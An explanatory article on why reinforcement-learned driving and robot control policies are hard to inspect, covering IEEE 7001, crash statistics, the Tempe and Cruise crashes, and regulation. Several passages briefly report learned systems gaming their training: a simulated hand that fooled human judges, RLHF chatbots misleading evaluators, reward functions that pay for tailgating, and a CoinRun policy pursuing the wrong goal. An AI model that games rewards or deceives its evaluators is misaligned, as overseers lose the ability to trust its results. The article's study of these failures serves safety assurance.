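# Transparency of reinforcement-learned control in self-driving cars and robots: why safety assurance asks for it and how it is done

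## What is a learned control policy, and why is it hard to inspect?

A control policy is the rule that turns what a machine senses into its next action. Engineers used to write that rule as equations with a handful of constants, and for many machines they still do. In a growing number of cars and robots, the rule is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple curves. A training procedure sets the network's constants, called weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one such procedure. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. No one writes the finished rule, but safety engineers, assessors and crash investigators still have to find out what it does and why. Transparency is the general term for whatever lets them do this.

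Legged robots are the clearest case of RL in working machines. Developers train a walking policy in simulation and then load it onto the robot. Boston Dynamics uses RL in part of the walking controller of its four-legged robot, Spot. The use of RL in cars is less visible to outsiders, though Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses it in training its driving software. Many other driving systems learn mainly by copying human drivers, so evidence about "AI driving" is often not evidence about RL.

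### From reward to policy

At each time step, the machine is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls any mapping from states to actions a policy, even if it performs badly. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

For example, a policy might control a car that follows another along a single lane. Its state is three numbers: the gap to the car ahead, its own speed and the lead car's speed. Its action is one number, an acceleration, which it updates ten times a second. The reward function adds points for progress and smooth driving and subtracts a large number for a collision. Published car-following policies are similar. The one in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes an acceleration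 from speed, relative speed and spacing, and is trained for safety, efficiency and comfort. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same inputs and limits acceleration and braking to 3 m/s², a limit taken from recorded car-following.

The algorithm does not try to raise the reward of the next tenth of a second alone. It tries to raise the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

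Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Traffic and the policy's own trial actions vary, so the target is the expected value of G, its average over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. In Santana's example, a constant reward of 1 with γ = 0.9 adds up to 10 over infinitely many steps. If the following car takes ten steps a second, a collision two seconds away counts for only 12 per cent of its full penalty at γ = 0.9 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), but 82 per cent at γ = 0.99. A low γ can therefore cause late braking, and someone who examines only the finished car could not tell that γ was the cause.

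The simulator calculates the result of each action. The simplest version needs only two calculations, one that updates the gap between the cars from the difference in their speeds and one that updates the car's speed from the chosen acceleration. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), the simulated car reaches any commanded acceleration instantly, whereas a real car responds with a delay, particularly when it speeds up. Differences like this between simulated and real cars make up the simulation gap.

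Training adjusts the weights in rounds. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the current policy first drives for a fixed number of steps, with some random variation in its accelerations. For each step, the algorithm estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than a second network had predicted. It then shifts the weights to make the accelerations that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable. A clipping rule removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round; 20 per cent worked best in the paper's tests. Without this rule, training on one of the seven simulated robots ended in a worse policy than the random one it started from. Schulman and colleagues ran a million steps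 on each robot, which for the following car would be about 28 hours of simulated driving.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to copy human drivers, uses no reward, unlike RL. Engineers record what people did in each state and train the network to match those actions as closely as possible. The policy is weak in states missing from the recordings. If it leaves slightly too small a gap, it drifts into situations that careful drivers seldom got into. Because it has few examples of these situations, it makes more errors and drifts further. Santana attributes the poor performance of many cloned policies to such compounding errors. An RL policy's own mistakes repeatedly lead it into these situations in the simulator, and each time the penalty discourages the actions that led there.

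A drawback of RL is that nobody demonstrates the right action, so an assessor has only the score to go on. With a cloned policy, the assessor can at least look at the recordings and ask whose driving it resembles. The two methods can overlap, however. In *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward measures how closely the simulated trajectory matches a recorded human one, so the policy learns to imitate through RL.

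### What an engineer finds in the weights

Schulman and colleagues gave their simulated robots a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and researchers still use that size. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about controlling a beam and not a vehicle, writes such a policy out in full. With a for the action and s for the state, the formula is:

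a = W₃ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Each W is a table of weights, each b a list of offsets, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For the following car, with its three inputs, W₁ holds 64 × 3 = 192 weights and b₁ holds 64 offsets. W₂ holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 and b₂ another 64. W₃ holds 64, and b₃ is a single number. That makes 4,481 parameters. (In training, the formula gives only the middle of a bell curve from which the algorithm draws the actual acceleration. On the road the car can simply use the middle.)

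So the rule is no secret to anyone who has the file. It fits on one line, and a laptop evaluates it in far less than a millisecond. Compare it with a rule that an engineer might write by hand for the same job:

a = k₁(g − d − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here g is the gap, v the car's own speed and u the lead car's speed. Each of the four constants has a physical meaning. The distance to keep at standstill is d, the time gap in seconds is T, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car corrects errors in distance and speed, respectively. An assessor who sees T = 0.3 can therefore object that the gap is too short before the car is driven.

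Nobody can object to a single number in the network in this way. Suppose one of the 192 weights in W₁ is −0.37 and multiplies the gap in the input to the twelfth unit. Whether a longer gap then makes the car speed up or brake depends on the 64 weights that lead out of that unit, on what the second layer does with the results, and on the two speeds. The speeds matter because they shift the input to each tanh unit, and a unit near the flat end of its curve hardly passes a change on. The same weight can therefore matter a great deal at 30 m/s and not at all at 5 m/s.

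Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so there is no point in asking what an individual weight is for. An engineer can swap any two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, and the car will drive exactly as before. She can also flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, because tanh is symmetrical about zero. For two hidden layers of 64 units, the number of equivalent weight files has 217 digits, and nearly all of these files differ from one another in almost every entry.

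The engineer cannot read the network, but she can run it. With only three inputs, she could evaluate it at every half metre of gap up to 100 m and every half metre per second of both speeds up to 40 m/s, about 1.3 million states, and plot the results. This is worth doing, and it would expose a policy that accelerates towards a stopped car. But it tests behaviour only at the grid points. It does not guarantee what happens between them or explain why the policy responds as it does. The method also does not scale, because even a small black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, too many for any grid to cover. Finally, the three inputs do not include whether the road is wet or whether a queue is forming two cars ahead, so even a perfect map of the policy would not cover those conditions.

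*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of learned driving systems in general rather than RL in particular, attributes the opacity of neural networks to their size and high level of abstraction. The car-following example suggests that size is the less important cause, because even a few thousand parameters are too many for a person to make sense of by reading them.

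### Three reasons why a system can be opaque

People who complain that a learned system is a black box may mean different things. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), an article about machine learning generally. The first is secrecy, where a company conceals how its system works to protect its business or to stop others from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most of the people affected don't have the specialist skill to read code and models. The third is that learned models work in a way that doesn't match how people reason, so even a specialist with full access cannot follow them.

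The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the maker of the following car will not hand over the weights or the reward function, a law or a contract can compel it to. If a judge cannot read the file, the court can appoint an expert. But even an expert with the complete policy will be unable to tell from reading it why the car did not brake. A rule that requires disclosure of only the weights therefore ends the secrecy without solving the harder problem of explaining the car's behavior.

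### Four things that can be transparent

Suppose a car driven by a learned policy brakes hard on a clear road and the car behind runs into it. Someone investigating the crash might want to see any of four kinds of relevant information.

The training record covers the reward function, discount factor, simulator, data, settings and software version used to produce the policy. The policy mechanism is how the finished network computes an acceleration from any values of its three inputs. A decision explanation gives the reasons for this one braking, for instance that the lead car's measured speed had dropped and that the gap did not affect the decision. The operating record is the log of what the car measured, computed and did in the seconds before the impact.

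A record of how a policy was trained does not necessarily reveal the mechanism by which it acts. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, only one component of the reward depends on relative speed, a safety term that applies when the car is closing in fast. The trained policy also reacts to small speed differences. The paper gives a sensible explanation, which is that reacting early may keep the car out of situations where the penalty would apply. But an assessor who had read only the reward function would not have predicted this response, although it was a welcome one in this case.

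*Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025), a paper on robots, divides transparency differently, into algorithmic, functional, operational and ethical kinds. Its algorithmic transparency covers both the core algorithms and the data processing. Grouping these causes little trouble for a hand-written controller, but with RL the training algorithm can be public, and even simple, while the policy it produced is neither.

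### Who needs which

A developer looking for a fault needs the training record and as much detail as she can get about how the policy works, because she can change the reward and train again. An assessor needs the same information to judge whether the tests covered what the policy might do. A crash investigator starts from the operating record and wants an explanation of one decision. The person in the driver's seat mostly wants to know what the car will do next.

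IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, builds on differences of this kind. Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021) and believed it was the first attempt to write a standard on transparency. The finished text, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), came out in March 2022. It covers all autonomous systems, learned or not, and names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and the lawyers and expert witnesses who advise in disputes. Developers are not included because they apply the standard. Each group has a scale of levels up to 5, and each level is a property that a system either demonstrably has or lacks. The draft's levels for two of the groups, in the working group's abridged version for robots, were as follows.

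| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
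| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

For certifiers, the draft started with documents showing how the maker had verified and validated the system. Higher levels could call for the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for learning systems, the composition and origin of the training data. Information about training data suits a cloned policy better than an RL one. The car-following policy was not trained on recorded driving, so the nearest equivalents are its simulator and reward function.

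On its own, a learned policy can meet level 2 of the investigators' scale but not level 3 or 4. Level 2 is easy for the following car, which only has to log three inputs and one output, with a time stamp, ten times a second. The policy is a fixed formula, so an investigator who has this log and the right version of the weights can recompute every acceleration exactly. Level 3 requires a record of high-level decisions, such as "follow" or "emergency stop", but the network makes no such decisions and only outputs an acceleration. Level 4 requires reasons, and there are none to log unless somebody adds a method that produces them. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple event recorders in driverless cars had shown what went wrong but not why. An RL policy with a flawless level 2 log would leave investigators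 in much the same position.

For users the order of difficulty is reversed, with level 4 easier to meet than level 3. A maker can answer a level 4 question, such as "What would you do if the car ahead stopped?", by putting the situation into a simulator and letting the policy drive. There is no comparably simple way to answer the level 3 question, "Why did you just do that?" The users' levels in the draft are not cumulative, so a maker could offer level 4 and skip level 3.

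Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that a bare claim of compliance means little, because under the draft a system complied once it reached level 1 for a single group. They wanted makers to state a level for every group and to justify any they left out. In their worked example, a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals gets level 3 for investigators. They reason that levels 4 and 5 are not essential because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. A maker of the following car could not make that argument. The working group also conceded that some of the higher levels, including those on verifying systems that learn, required techniques that were not yet ready to apply.

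## Why is good test performance not enough?

The most direct way to judge a policy is to let it drive and count the crashes. This requires no access to the weights or the reward function, and it works the same way for a neural network, a hand-written rule or a human driver. But because fatal crashes are very rare, the policy would have to drive for a very long time before a low count might make it unnecessary to ask how the policy works.

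### How far a fleet has to drive

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this figure in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, to ask how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Suppose that a fleet causes r deaths per mile and that this rate stays constant. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is then e⁻ʳⁿ. The longer the clean record, the less plausible a rate as high as r becomes. At confidence level C, an assessor can rule it out once the probability has fallen to 1 − C, which happens at

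n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

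That is the lowest requirement, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more frequent, so a fleet can gather evidence about them sooner. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives a requirement of 3.9 million miles without an injury.

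The calculation assumes a constant rate, which a policy has, at best, only until someone changes it. Suppose a fleet of following cars has driven 275 million miles without a death, and the developer then retrains the policy with a slightly different reward. The new version starts with no miles driven. After it has driven ten million miles without a death, the formula supports only the claim that it causes fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

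The miles driven with the old version are still good evidence about the brakes and the sensors, and the recordings can serve as test cases. The new version may well be nearly the same, as most engineers would argue, but a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. Anyone who wants to use the old policy's record as evidence for the new one has to show what changed and what did not, which requires knowing something about the policies themselves.

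A simulator can supply 275 million miles cheaply, but only in traffic that the developers thought to program. If the simulated lead car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the policy may learn a gap that is adequate for gentle braking and nothing else. Any number of further runs in the same simulator would confirm that it is safe. (Testers can also search deliberately for rare failures, a method that belongs with the safety case.)

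### A reward that pays for tailgating

Some faults are visible in the training record before the car has driven. Suppose the developer has set a following car's reward for progress a little too high, so that tailgating earns 0.02 more per step than keeping a safe distance. Over a trip of 1,000 steps (100 seconds), tailgating earns an extra 20. A crash subtracts 100, so if tailgating causes one extra crash in every 1,000 trips, it lowers the expected reward by 0.1 per trip. The net gain from tailgating is 19.9 per trip, so the optimal policy tailgates.

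The extra reward still exceeds the expected crash penalty when future rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward over a trip shrinks to about 2 when counted from the start, and the expected penalty is at most 0.1.

An assessor who reads the reward function can find this fault without knowing the crash risk. She divides the gain from tailgating, 20, by the crash penalty, 100, and sees that tailgating increases the expected reward unless it causes an extra crash in at least one trip out of five. No sane developer would knowingly accept that trade-off. For tailgating to reduce the expected reward at one extra crash per 1,000 trips, the penalty would have to exceed 20,000.

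Tests might also have found the problem, given enough trips. In 1,000 test trips, there is a 37 per cent chance that tailgating causes no extra crash. The chance falls to 5 per cent with 3,000 trips, which a simulator can easily run. But one extra crash per 1,000 trips of less than two minutes is an unrealistically high risk, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the risk were one extra crash per 100,000 trips, testers would need 300,000 trips to reach the same 5 per cent, and the expected penalty would drop to 0.001. Rarer crashes therefore do less to discourage tailgating during training and are also harder to find in tests.

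Real reward functions have had the same fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2023) applies a similar calculation to published reward functions from research projects, not from cars on sale. Most of those that could be evaluated implied a tolerance for crashes far higher than that of ordinary human drivers.

The calculation shows what the reward encourages, but the trained policy may behave differently. It may never learn to tailgate, or it may develop habits that nobody could have predicted from the reward, like the car-following policy that reacted to small speed differences. An alarming reward function is therefore a good reason to stop, but a policy can still be unsafe when its reward function looks sensible.

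### Policies that succeeded by the wrong rule

When two things always occur together in training, a policy can also learn to respond to the wrong one and still do well in every test. Three experiments from the past decade produced this failure in different ways.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) replaced the hand-written reward with human judgement. People watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one, a network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for RL. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's announcement of the work also described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the judges as if it were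 grasping it. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. The example is clear but anecdotal, since OpenAI gave no success rates for it.

The reward in this experiment recorded what the judges believed, so a high score showed only that the grasp looked real to them. The white lines fixed one illusion in one scene. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) later reported a related effect in chatbots. After training on human approval, the models' wrong answers fooled evaluators more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

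*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies behavioural cloning rather than RL. Its opening example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network given a view of the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. It will match held-out recordings better than a network given only a view of the road, but it will be useless for driving, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The paper cites a simulated driving experiment with the same pattern. A network given information about the recent past predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately than one without it, but drove only a little over half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

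The team then reproduced the problem on purpose in video games and simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. To fix it, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset either by asking an expert what to do in selected states or by letting the network act with different subsets and scoring the results. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the light and the braking coincide in all of it. Waymo's engineers had already met the problem and used a cruder fix in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), their driving policy trained to imitate human drivers. They deleted the car's past positions from half of the training examples so that the network could not simply continue its previous motion.

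The third experiment did use RL. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The training used 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end. The policy played well, including on new levels of the same type. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. The policy had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward in training.

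Placing the coin at random in about 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. In another game from the paper, the player needs keys to open chests, and only the chests earn a reward. A policy trained on levels where keys were scarce collected far more keys than it could use when they were plentiful. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) later examined a policy from the same family that runs through a maze to find cheese. It identified eleven channels in the network that track the position of the cheese, and altering them could partly redirect the policy.

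For safety assurance, CoinRun is the most worrying of the three. The reward was correct, nobody was fooled, and the policy passed any test drawn from the same levels. With enough testing, the mileage formula would have certified it at any confidence level. Still, the experiments are small, and de Haan's and Langosco's teams knew in advance which feature to vary, which an assessor of a real car would not. The results prove that such failures can happen, but not how often they occur in a car. An assessor can still use the training record to choose tests. If she knows that the coin was always on the right in training, she can test the policy with the coin somewhere else.

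### What the log showed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a human operator at the wheel. Nobody has shown that an RL policy played any part in the crash, but the case is relevant because the system logged its intermediate outputs. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used these logs to trace the system's errors almost from one tenth of a second to the next in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

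| Seconds before impact | Object classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
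| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and plan for a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman when she was still more than 100 metres away, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as an object that had just appeared. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

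Two further design choices meant the car could not avoid the collision at the last moment. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. It also could not brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognised the emergency. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

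The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The car's inward-facing camera showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she kept her phone. Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and oversight of operators, also contributed.

Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, so if most of those trips were complete, they had covered some 560,000 miles there without killing anyone. In the eighteen months before the crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode across all its test locations, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. An assessor with only these figures might have concluded that the main danger came from other drivers.

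### What the log showed in San Francisco

The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. There is no public evidence that an RL policy caused this either.

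Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published the results in January 2024. Exponent found from the logs that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to move out of traffic. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs remained visible to a side camera. The car stopped for good when the software detected abnormal wheel motion and treated it as a vehicle fault.

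Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, so the car would have passed a test that rewarded it for clearing the lane. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and estimated that a similar crash with a serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the problem at least once.

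The logs were useful only to people who could see them. California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits after saying that the company had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. This was secrecy, the first of Burrell's kinds of opacity, and better engineering would not have fixed it. One remedy is a legal duty to record and report crash data.

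### From a crash to a tested repair

Both investigations followed ordinary quality control, in which engineers look for the root cause of a problem, fix it, and check that the fix works and has broken nothing else. Each of these steps requires some kind of transparency.

To find the root cause, the Tempe investigators could trace the weak braking back to the predicted path, then to the classification, and finally to the rule that deleted the object's history. The controller in the following car has no such chain of intermediate outputs. An engineer can tell from its log whether the car measured the gap wrongly or responded wrongly to a correct measurement. If the response was wrong, she has to check the training record to find out whether the reward encouraged it or the simulator never included the situation. If the developer did not keep that record, the engineer has only the controller's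 4,481 weights to examine.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests, including old crashes, after every change. Uber did this with the Tempe crash by rebuilding the scene in simulation and running its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. A fixed recording can show whether new software recognises the pedestrian, but not what happens once the car brakes earlier than it did, because the cameras would then have recorded different images. A simulator has to generate what follows, so the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

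Correcting a system's behavior in one crash scenario is also weak evidence of how it will behave in other situations. Uber had delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. After removing the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

A fix is traceable if an engineer can say which change addressed which fault and which cars have it. The NTSB could identify the software version in the crashed car, 2018.071.3pl, and establish that Uber's other cars of the same model had been using the same system. It could also match the repairs to the causes. After the repairs, Uber's software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. The limit on how fast braking could increase rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, which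 cuts the time to full braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

A developer cannot edit one rule in an RL policy and leave the others alone. She has to change the reward or add the missing situation to the simulator, then train again, which may change almost every weight. The new policy may brake for a pedestrian the old one missed but also follow trucks more closely, and she could not see this by inspecting the weights. She therefore needs more regression tests than an engineer who has changed one line of code. She also needs to record the reward, simulator and settings that produced each set of weights, so that she can tell which change made the difference.

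### The argument that results are enough

Critics of transparency requirements can point out that society already trusts human drivers without inspecting how they make decisions. A learner takes a driving test of perhaps half an hour, has her eyesight checked, and may then drive for decades. If she crashes, her explanation may be wrong even when she is honest. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position.

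Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. Alex London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) uses this kind of example to argue that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Demanding readable policies would therefore lead to avoidable deaths if it kept a safer car off the road.

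Evidence from Waymo's driverless taxis strongly supports this argument. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Over that distance, they had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than the average human driver would have had in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, against an expected 58). Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault. In September 2026, the company called the data "unequivocal".

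Waymo's employees developed the methods, but they published them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which was peer-reviewed, covers the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Of the crash types compared with human benchmarks, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Waymo also publishes the mileage and crash lists that outsiders need to repeat the calculation.

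Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the difference is not simply due to comparing new cars with old ones.

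The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only those crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

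The crash figures cover the whole system, including its sensors, its maps and the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations, so they cannot show how much Waymo's use of RL in training contributes. That hardly matters to someone deciding whether to get into the taxi. She has better statistical evidence about how safely it drives than she has for almost any human driver, and she doesn't need to know how the network works to use that evidence.

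### What the crash rates cannot settle

Separate analyses with different definitions agree that, on the whole, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, so this result is hard to dispute. The size of the reduction depends more on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes over different periods. But Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the one for Phoenix. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but from a small sample.

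The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A car that beats this average makes the roads safer, since those people are on the roads, but it may still drive worse than a sober and attentive person. Waymo acknowledges that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Its mileage now almost equals the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation, but that figure requires a record without deaths and a benchmark that fits the roads. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person. The taxi had done nothing wrong, but a count that ignores fault has to include the crash.

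The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers evaluating automatic emergency braking routinely pool several manufacturers. Both points are fair for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but they are less helpful for assessing the next release. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026 alone, and a fault introduced in the latest version would at first barely change the total. Human drivers do not pose this problem, because no update changes all of them at once. The Cruise software that misjudged a collision was installed in 950 cars, any of which could have made the same mistake.

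A good record in one operating domain also doesn't automatically carry over to another. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars in the data travelled only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. A policy that learned to follow lane markings and one that learned to follow the kerb might have identical records in Phoenix but behave differently in snow. To assess safety in snow, an assessor can either wait for crashes there or find out what the system uses to detect the lane.

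Outcome data also leave differences between crash types unexplained. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is for front-to-rear collisions. It had 88, where human drivers would have had 169. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human benchmark. The larger share does not by itself indicate a fault. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a crash type whose rate falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of the crashes that remain. Intersection crashes have fallen by 96 per cent, so the other types make up a larger share even if they have also become rarer.

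Some of the 88 collisions may have happened because the taxis braked in ways that the people behind them didn't expect. The count doesn't show how many did, since it includes collisions in which the taxi was hit as well as those in which it hit something. An investigator would have to go through the crashes one by one, check in the operating record whether the taxi braked and what it had detected, and then work out why it responded as it did. If it braked for nothing, the developer has a fault to repair, even though the taxis' overall record is far better than a human driver's.

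The IIHS attributed 159 police-reportable crashes to automated cars, 50 of them to Cruise's, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other operator published its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Judging safety by results therefore still requires some transparency about miles and crashes, even if not about networks.

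Crash results also arrive too late to inform the release decision, because someone has to approve each new version before it has driven any miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo states that its crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It makes that judgement before release, using tests, acceptance criteria and a safety case, and later uses the crash figures to check whether the judgement was sound.

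## What do laws require makers of cars and robots to disclose?

An authority can judge a new version of a driving system only by what the maker discloses until that version has its own crash record. The main vehicle and machinery laws require makers to provide an account of how they manage safety, evidence that the product is safe enough, and logs of what it did. They seldom entitle anyone to the reason for a particular action. Most of the material goes to authorities in confidence, so a passenger or someone hurt in a crash may never see it. The vehicle rules apply to automated driving whether or not the maker used RL.

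### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They share a technical basis but differ in legal force. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and Canada can each choose whether to turn into national law.

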